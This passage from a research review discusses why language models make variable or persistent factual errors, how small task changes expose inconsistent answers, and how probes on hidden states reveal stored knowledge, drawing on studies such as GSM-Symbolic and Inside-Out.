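With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were variable and 36% were persistent. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once. The researchers then added a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The variable share hardly changed, at 64%. The persistent share fell to 4%, and the remaining share rose to 32%.

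An error stops counting as persistent if the model says "I don't know" even once, even if it stated a wrong answer without hesitation under all the other prompts, including the original one. The drop from 36% to 4% therefore shows that the models could express doubt about most of these questions, not that they reliably did.

It is just as easy for an error to count as variable. For half of its variable errors, Gemma answered correctly on at most 17% of the paraphrases, and for half of its own, Llama did so on at most 13%, or about four or five out of 30. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. To check whether the paraphrases were giving the answer away, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question. The typical difference was close to zero for both kinds of error.

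The categories matter because they predict which errors existing methods can fix. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. The averages for those seven were:

| | Variable errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, no invitation to express doubt | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Missed, with the invitation | 35.9% | 50.4% |
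| Corrected if detected, no invitation | 29.5% | 3.9% |
| Corrected if detected, with the invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% |

Kim and colleagues call persistent errors a blind spot. The correction rates support this, but the detection rates without the invitation do not, since the methods missed both kinds of error about equally often. The wide definition of "persistent" probably explains much of the difference from Tan and colleagues' results, because it includes wrong answers that differ from each other, which a disagreement-based detector can still catch.

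With the invitation, the only persistent errors left are those the model states without any doubt under every prompt, and the methods missed half of them. These made up only 4% of all errors, and miss rates for persistent errors varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 25 to 34 points. Miss rates also don't count false alarms, so a useless method that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

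One objection is that the gap in correction rates is circular. Errors count as persistent only if new prompts failed to fix them, so methods that work by prompting the model again are bound to fail. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. The reply is reasonable, although a method that changes how the model picks its words still resembles the decoding changes in the test. The result is most useful as a practical prediction that if ten paraphrases don't produce the right answer, another method that takes little compute probably won't either.

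### Why a persistent error need not mean a missing fact

Further testing can only remove errors from the persistent category, so Kim and colleagues treat the category's share as an upper bound on the share of facts that the model cannot be made to state.

Their labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on 30, with a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the 30 paraphrases were all much the same kind of prompt, and other kinds may succeed where these fail.

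Reasoning is one example. All of the instructions asked for a short factual answer, which left the model no room to work towards it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, letting a model reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not otherwise state reliably. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the order in which the model had learned a fact. The leading models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, even though obscure facts are the ones people would most readily assume a model lacks. The gap in recall between obscure and popular facts was much larger, often more than 25%.

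The decoding settings may also have hidden some right answers. Apart from greedy decoding, Kim and colleagues used temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 and kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 80% or 95%. An answer that starts with a less probable token could never appear, however many samples they drew. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that right answers are sometimes among those excluded. Rewarding the model for its own rare correct answers, a form of reinforcement learning, made such answers more reliable without teaching the model new facts.

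A small hint can recover many more right answers. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. They left out questions with one-token answers, since the hint would have been the whole answer. On English questions, the hint corrected 40–50% of the errors for all models except the three weakest, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. For the three weakest, the share was lower, down to a fifth.

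The hint carries information. If the answer is a US president and the first token is "Roose", the model has little left to recall. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the models had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right ones with more confidence, which suggests that they recognised the answer. When the models reasoned without the hint, they could also correct most of the errors that it had fixed.

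These errors came from a single greedy answer, so many of them would have varied in Kim and colleagues' test anyway. The experiment shows that a model can answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge stored, but it doesn't show how many persistent errors are of this kind. It also offers no practical fix. When the researchers searched over possible first characters without knowing the answer, accuracy hardly improved, because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings above the right ones.

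A model can also repeat an error because it has learned a falsehood, as with Rosa Parks, and it may have learned the truth as well. "Evidence from inside the model" covers confident errors by models that have stored the right answer.

The upper bound has a weakness of its own, because lucky guesses could push the persistent share below the true share of missing facts.

### Separating bias from variance

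Sorting errors into two categories hides differences of degree, such as between a model that is right once in 30 attempts and one that is right 29 times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts instead:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but their method works for any question with a known answer.

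For a multiple-choice question, one version of the formula gives the right option a value of 1 and every other option 0, then measures squared distances from these values. If $p_c$ is the share of runs in which the model picks option *c*, this gives

$$2(1-p_{\text{right}})=\Big[(1-p_{\text{right}})^2+\sum_{c\,\neq\,\text{right}}p_c^2\Big]+\Big[1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big]$$

The first bracket is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The variance is the same as the chance that two runs disagree, from "Running the same prompt again". Four invented questions show how the parts behave:

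| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Three wrong options, equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong option | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise one wrong option | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, which gives 26% for these four questions. They call this share "error-incoherence", but it doesn't measure contradictions between answers to related questions. A model with a high share can still be accurate. The last model in the table is the most accurate, and nearly all of its error is variance.

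The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They ran each multiple-choice knowledge question 30 times, taking three samples with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance therefore reflects both random sampling and changes to the prompt.

The variable share rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting. Difficulty could explain much of this, since models write more on harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs still had a clearly higher variable share, with about the same accuracy. On coding tasks, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

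Length may not be the cause, because a model could write more after it has already gone wrong. When the researchers allowed a model more reasoning, accuracy improved and the variable share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had a lower variable share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on hard questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Larger models still made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

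Tan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since the errors left in their larger models were increasingly consistent, but both findings can be true. Tan and colleagues asked short factual questions, which resemble the easy questions on which Hägele and colleagues also found that the variable share of errors fell as models grew. A large model's mistakes may therefore stay mostly the same when it recalls facts and mostly vary when it works through a long problem. If so, asking again is a better check on a long piece of reasoning than on a date or a name.

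### What each kind of error calls for

Averaging *E* independent attempts reduces variance to 1/*E* of its original value but leaves bias unchanged. Averaging ten attempts cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.55 for the model in the table that is right half the time, but has no effect on the error of the model that always picks the same wrong option. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, using averages of up to 32 attempts. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents because many real-world actions can't be undone.

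Variable errors may therefore need only more attempts, a different wording or more time to reason. Calderon and colleagues recommend that developers train a model further after the first stage if it has stored facts but fails to recall them, and use more data or a larger model if it hasn't stored them. The reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning* works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally, so it suits variable errors and cannot supply a missing fact.

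Of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, while the others corrected almost none. Outside knowledge helps only if it contains the fact the model needs, which may be why these methods didn't correct more. Kim and colleagues advise rewording the prompt first, because bringing in outside knowledge takes more resources and variable errors may not need it. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that they reviewed, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether rewording the prompt would fix the error.

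A second model can help find persistent errors, since different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a classifier on the internal activity of both. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The second model is less useful for detecting misconceptions common in both models' training data.

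Looking up a document can make a model's answers less stable. Ganesh and colleagues added a search step that found a Wikipedia passage and put it in the prompt. The models made fewer errors overall, but many persistent errors became variable because different wordings of a question led to different passages. For example, a model had consistently said that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With the search step, it gave the correct year, 1989, only when the wording retrieved the right passage, and its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

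That change was an improvement, since the model was now sometimes right and its inconsistent answers were a sign of possible error. But the search step also made some correct answers inconsistent. One model had consistently and correctly said that a man named Lyggett trained Croatia's national boxing team. With search, different wordings of the question retrieved different passages, some unrelated, and the model sometimes chose a wrong answer. The search method matched passages by the words they shared with the question, which makes it especially sensitive to rewording. A method that searches by meaning might reduce this problem.

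## Changing the task slightly: uneven responses and incoherent answers

Unlike a rewording, a small change to a task can change the right answer. If the voting age is 18, a person can't vote the day before their 18th birthday but can vote the next day. Consecutive whole numbers alternate between odd and even. A model that drifted gradually from "no" to "yes" around the age of 18, or that called 41 and 42 both odd because they are close together, would be wrong. Income tax involves both sudden and gradual changes. The rate jumps at each threshold, but the new rate usually applies only to income above the threshold, so the tax due rises gradually.

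When a straight line separates two classes of points, faulty changes in a model's labels are easy to spot. A straight path across the plane can cross the boundary at most once, so if the model's label changes more than once along the path, at least one of its labels is wrong.

### Sorting points into two classes

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped where models switch from one label to another. They generated points from two classes and wrote each one in the prompt as a pair of numbers with a label, such as "64 24" with the label "Bar". The model had to label a new pair. They asked about every point on a 50 by 50 grid, which took 2,500 prompts per map, and coloured each point by the model's answer. They tested five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

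In the simplest task, a straight line could separate the classes. Standard classifiers, such as a support vector machine, divided the plane cleanly. The language models, given 128 labelled examples, produced fragmented regions with irregular edges. Larger models' regions were not clearly smoother, and GPT-4o's were fragmented too. Llama-2-7B's regions stayed fragmented even with 256 examples. The models also produced fragmented regions when one class formed a circle inside the other and when the classes formed two interlocking half-moons.

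Random sampling cannot explain the open models' maps, because for these models Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of the two label tokens and chose the label with the higher score.

The models were often accurate despite their irregular maps. As the number of examples grew, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 100 new test points rose about as fast as that of the standard classifiers. Both results are possible because the test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid covered the whole rectangle, including the empty space around and between the clusters. A language model can therefore be accurate on typical cases even if its internal model of the task is unreliable.

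### Why the regions break up

Some of the fragments come from turning probabilities into labels. If a model gives "Foo" a probability of 51% at one point and 49% at the next, its output has barely changed, but the map changes colour. Where the probability stays near 50% over a wide area, small fluctuations scatter both colours across it. When Zhao and colleagues stored the numbers in Llama-2-7B with 4 bits instead of 8, the labels flipped mainly in such areas. These fragments indicate that the model had no clear answer there. If the area is far from the true boundary, this is still a weakness, but a less serious one than a confident wrong label.

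The way a model reads numbers could also matter. A support vector machine receives 39 and 40 as neighbouring quantities, but a language model receives them as text, in which "39" shares a digit with "31" and none with "40". To bypass this, the researchers attached a new input layer to a Llama model, fed it the numerical values directly and trained it on classification tasks. The resulting regions were smoother than when they trained only a new output layer. This fits the explanation, although the new input layer may also have helped in other ways.

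Sensitivity to the order of the examples is harder to justify. Llama-3-8B produced a different map for each of five orderings of the same 32 examples. The order carries no information about which class a point belongs to, so a sound method of classifying the points would ignore it.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to smooth the maps by training a Llama model on 1,000 generated classification tasks, then testing it on tasks with different settings. The regions became smoother when they tuned either the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, or the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt. Tuning only the output layer helped less, even though the model trained on the same kind of tasks. This suggests that much of the problem arises before the output layer.

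Training Llama-3-8B only on tasks with a straight boundary also made its regions smoother for circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes. These language models are transformers, and small transformers trained from scratch learned smooth boundaries, so broken-up regions are not an inevitable result of the design.

The order effect and the results of tuning are good evidence that the models lacked a reliable procedure for this task when prompted in this way. They are weaker evidence about what the models could do after a little training or with a different prompt. The prompt asked for only a label, so the models had no chance to work out a dividing line first. The newest model in the study is GPT-4o, from 2024. A current reasoning model that worked out a rule before answering could produce a very different map.

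### Moving gradually between two words

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found much smoother behaviour when they changed the input inside the model. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and put the mixture into the question "Are … red?" As the proportion of "bananas" increased, Llama 3's answer changed gradually from "yes" to "no". When asked whether the mixture was a fruit, the model answered "yes" throughout.

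The researchers repeated this with 50 pairs of things and four yes-or-no questions about each pair, using 40 steps between the two ends. They measured the sharpest change along the way relative to the total change:

$$S=\frac{\max_x |f'(x)|}{\max_x f(x)-\min_x f(x)}$$

Here *f* is the model's score for an answer and *x* is the position between the two words. If *x* runs from 0 to 1, a steady change gives a value of 1, and a change that happens entirely within one of the 40 steps gives about 40. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had sharper changes than the other models.

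In another experiment, Marro and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of four repeated words, such as "apple apple apple apple", and asked models how many fruits the sentence mentioned. The most probable answer often passed through several of the numbers from 4 down to 1. Across six models, they found almost three times as many different answers as a model that ignored the weights would have given.

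These results don't conflict with the fragmented maps. A transformer is built from continuous operations, so a small enough change to an embedding must produce a small change in the scores, apart from rounding. But a written prompt cannot contain a token halfway between "39" and "40". Replacing one with the other switches between separate embeddings, and the resulting scores need not be similar. The plots also differ because Marro and colleagues show probabilities, while Zhao and colleagues show labels. If plotted as a label, even the gradual answer about redness would switch abruptly at 50%.

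A smooth response also doesn't show that the model understands anything about the mixture, because there is no right answer about a fruit halfway between an apple and a banana. For some models, the most common answer for the mixture's colour was green. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent an intermediate fruit that is neither red nor yellow, but a simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green.

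### From "slightly" to "drastically"

Words such as "slightly" and "substantially" form a rough scale, and an AI agent may have to turn them into numbers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 does this. Tabach told the model that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, then had it set the share of their time that went to it. Tabach used ten such words and ran each prompt 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7.

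When the prompt did not give the current share, the ten words produced only five different median values at temperature 0. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "dramatically" and "drastically" led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly". When the prompt gave a current share of 75%, every word led to 80%.

The sharpest jump came when the current share was 89%. At temperature 0, the five weakest words always raised the share slightly. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never changed it, because the model replied in text without using the tool that sets the share. "Dramatically" left it unchanged in 29 of 30 runs, but "drastically" raised it in 28 of 30, typically to about 91%.

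Part of this jump is reasonable. The share cannot exceed 100%, so a substantial increase from 89% may be impossible, and making no change is defensible. Tabach suggests that "drastically" works like "as much as possible", a request the model can still meet. But "dramatically" means nearly the same and led to the same 70% in the other test. The 100% limit applies equally to both words, so treating them in opposite ways looks like a fault.

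The other results are harder to judge without a human comparison. People might also treat the four weakest words alike, and Tabach suggests that "moderately" may come across as a call for restraint. The experiment did not include a plain request for more time without an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's default for any increase. It also covers only one model and one invented task.

### The same maths problem with new numbers

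In school maths, the experimenter knows exactly how the right answer should change when the problem changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Each version needed the same steps as the original. They tested 25 models, using greedy decoding for all except OpenAI's o1 models, which did not allow it. In a further test, they added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

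| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They cited three results: scores varied between sets of new problems, most models scored lower on the new problems than on the originals, and irrelevant details caused large drops in scores.

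The variation between sets is the weakest of these arguments. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores, over 50 sets of 100 problems, were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance alone would produce such gaps. If a model solves each problem with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems, in percentage points, is

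$$\sqrt{100\,p\,(1-p)}$$

At Gemma's average of 79.1%, the expected standard deviation is 4.1 points, and the actual one was 3.0. The best and worst of 50 random results usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of about 13 points is normal.

The variation does show that Gemma sometimes failed on templates it could also solve. If it had always solved the same 79 templates and always failed the other 21, its score would have been the same on every set. Let $p_t$ be the share of versions of template *t* that it solves. The variance of its score is then the sum of $p_t(1-p_t)$ over all templates, which was about 9. Templates that it never solves add nothing to this sum, and no template adds more than its error rate, $1-p_t$. So at least 9 of its 21 errors per set were on templates that it solved with other names or numbers. These variable errors show that its method was unreliable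 on those templates, but an arithmetic slip could cause them as easily as a failure of reasoning.

### Did the new numbers make the problems harder?

Models may have scored lower on the new problems because they had seen the originals in training or because the new problems were harder. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the original problem involves 62 toys, but the new versions use between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made addition mistakes and estimated the effect of these larger numbers. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the new ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's actual 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point. Because the estimate comes from a single template, it shows only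 that larger numbers could explain the drop in some models.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) checked the whole set and found that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. They then reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the new versions than on the original problems. For four of those eight, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers.

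Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the worked solutions in the prompt to see what was going wrong. For Phi-2, the gap disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which points to weak arithmetic in the model. For Gemma 2B, the gap disappeared when the prompt made the model list the known quantities first, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of them. Two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, showed the gap only with the original prompt and were largely unaffected by larger numbers. The researchers attribute the drop in these two models to patterns learned in training.

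The 12 models without a significant drop may still have had a small one. With only 100 original problems, each with one set of numbers, the comparison could easily miss a drop of a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the score on those 100 problems as exact, and they acknowledge that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Their results table may also contain an error, because several pairs of models have identical scores on the new problems. For example, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version both score 74.6%, although they score 61% and 74% on the originals.

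The drop was small or absent for the strongest models of the time. GPT-4o scored nearly the same on both sets, so its result does not support the claim that it could solve only problems it had already seen.

### Details that should not matter

Adding irrelevant details lowered scores far more than changing the numbers did. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra detail did not bring most scores back up.

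*GSM-Symbolic* presents this as a failure to understand the problem. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many such details are ambiguous, and that a reader may reasonably assume a detail is there for a reason. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant details, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 details to be truly irrelevant.

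In the replication, scores with the unfiltered details fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 filtered problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 0–2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o is the most informative case because it had lost about 32 points in 2024. Its recovery must come from the change in the problems rather than from better models.

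The filter may have made the test too easy. A detail that misleads one model is more likely to look relevant to another, so GPT-5.5 may have removed the problems most likely to show the weakness. A second model kept 36% of the same details, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only weakly. With the second model's selection, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. A test with 117 problems could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points.

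Some of the original examples are more ambiguous than others. One is about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could think the donated items should not count. The kiwi problem is clearer because small kiwis still count towards the total, so a model that subtracts them has made a mistake, even if the odd detail prompted it. The replication shows that ambiguity could account for most of the drop, and that GPT-4o and two newer Claude models can ignore clearly irrelevant details.

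### The street map behind a set of routes

A model can also give good answers that do not fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between places in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both produced legal routes for new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

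The usual check is whether the next direction is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show why this check is too easy to pass. In their version, players keep dropping discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should allow it after that route but not the other. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

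| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next direction is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Same continuations from the same situation | 10% | 50% |
| Finds the continuations that separate two situations | 20% | 100% |
| Legal routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Legal routes, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69% | 99% |
| Legal routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Legal routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

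The researchers also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This suggests that the model's errors were not just random mistakes made despite having an accurate map.

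In the detour test, the program sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one. The training routes for the shortest-route model averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes would include at least one. About a third of routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that had one, which is strong evidence that this model had learned routes without learning a usable map.

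The random-walk model treated the same situation differently in half of the comparisons, yet it still reached its destination 97% of the time when half of its steps were open to replacement. One reason for this gap is that the comparison test is all or nothing. A pair of routes fails if their sets of allowed continuations differ at all, which can happen when a single probability moves from 1.1% to 0.9%. A failed comparison therefore proves that the implied map is imperfect, but the detour results are better evidence of whether it is good enough to use.

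Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificial games passed their tests and coped with detours, while one trained on championship games did neither. Variety in the training games seems to have mattered more than expert play.

They also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time, and the best of the eight models managed 53%. These answers are incoherent in the strict sense, because a statement cannot both fit and contradict the same set of possible arrangements. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the puzzles are too simple to show how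 today's reasoning models would do.

### Definitions that a model fails to apply

People who can explain a concept can usually use it, which is why an exam can test understanding with a few questions. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this may not hold for language models. They call it a "potemkin" when a model correctly answers the questions that would establish understanding in a person, but then misapplies the concept in a way that no person who understood it would. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

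"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. They were then asked to classify, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. The reported failure rates were 55% for classifying and 40% for each of the other two tasks. The classification rate is scaled so that random guessing between two options would score 100%, which means the models gave the wrong label about 27% of the time.

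In a separate test, the researchers had a model write an example of a concept and then asked the same model, in a new conversation, whether the text was an example of it. A "no" contradicts the model's earlier answer, so the researchers could detect inconsistency without having anyone else judge which answer was right. Such contradictions were common in some models and rare in others.

The contradictions are good evidence that a correct definition does not guarantee correct use. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks understanding, because that conclusion assumes that people who can define a concept don't make these mistakes. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, so a fair comparison would give people the same tasks. Writing a line that rhymes also requires more than recognising one, so a model may know the rule and still fail to apply it. Asking for several attempts,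 or letting the model check its line before answering, would help to distinguish errors in applying the rule, which vary between attempts, from a misunderstanding of the concept, which persists.

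## Evidence from inside the model

When a model answers wrongly or inconsistently, its output rarely shows whether it has stored the right answer. Researchers with a copy of the model can examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can read the probabilities it assigned to answers it did not give, train a classifier to find signs of the right answer in its intermediate calculations, or alter those calculations and see whether the output changes.

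### Reading the probabilities directly

A researcher can test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement in English with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The right verb to follow it is "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word should come next. The prompt is a harder test because the model has to answer a question about the grammatical pattern as well as follow it.

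Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With few exceptions, reading the probabilities gave results at least as good as prompting. The two methods also agreed less when the task and the prompt were further from plain next-word prediction.

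Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical pattern. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its prompted answers as its performance. They also report Roni Katzir's objection that a model's failures are failures of competence because, unlike a person, a model gains nothing from extra time. That argument is weaker for models that reason before answering, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning often helps models state facts they had stored but failed to retrieve.

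Probabilities are harder to interpret for facts than for grammar, because they depend on how common a phrase is as well as whether it is right. Two sentences that differ only in "has" and "have" make a fair comparison, but a false answer may be a much more common name than the true one.

### Training a probe on hidden states

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

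$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state. The probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from answers labelled right or wrong. This training does not change the language model.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful hidden state is at "Hartford". Earlier studies had often used the last token of the response. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors by Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on Winobias (a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to) and on maths.

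| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. They trained further probes to predict the type of question from the hidden state of a single greedy answer. Across four models, the probes were good at identifying questions with more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84–0.90) but much worse at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59–0.67). Hidden states therefore show clear signs of scattered answers but only weak signs of repeated errors, which comparing samples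 also misses.

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information related to correctness, but the model may not use that information when it generates an answer. The information may also have little to do with the particular answer. For example, if a model is bad at questions about sport, a probe that only detects whether a question is about sport will predict many of its errors.

### Right answers that a model rarely or never gives

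Having the probe compare different answers to the same question can reduce this second problem, because the topic is the same for each answer. Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. For questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30–40 points in some cases. Accuracy improved little on questions the model usually got right.

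Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a measure of knowledge. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs with the right answer scored higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from a probe or from the model's output probabilities. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average *K* than every score based on output probabilities.

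They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the true answer if it was missing. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
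|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives both right answers a probability below one half and scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". It could also have done well here by learning that product names often include the manufacturer's name. That rule would not help with questions about spouses or authors, where the probe also beat the other scores. Over all the questions, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

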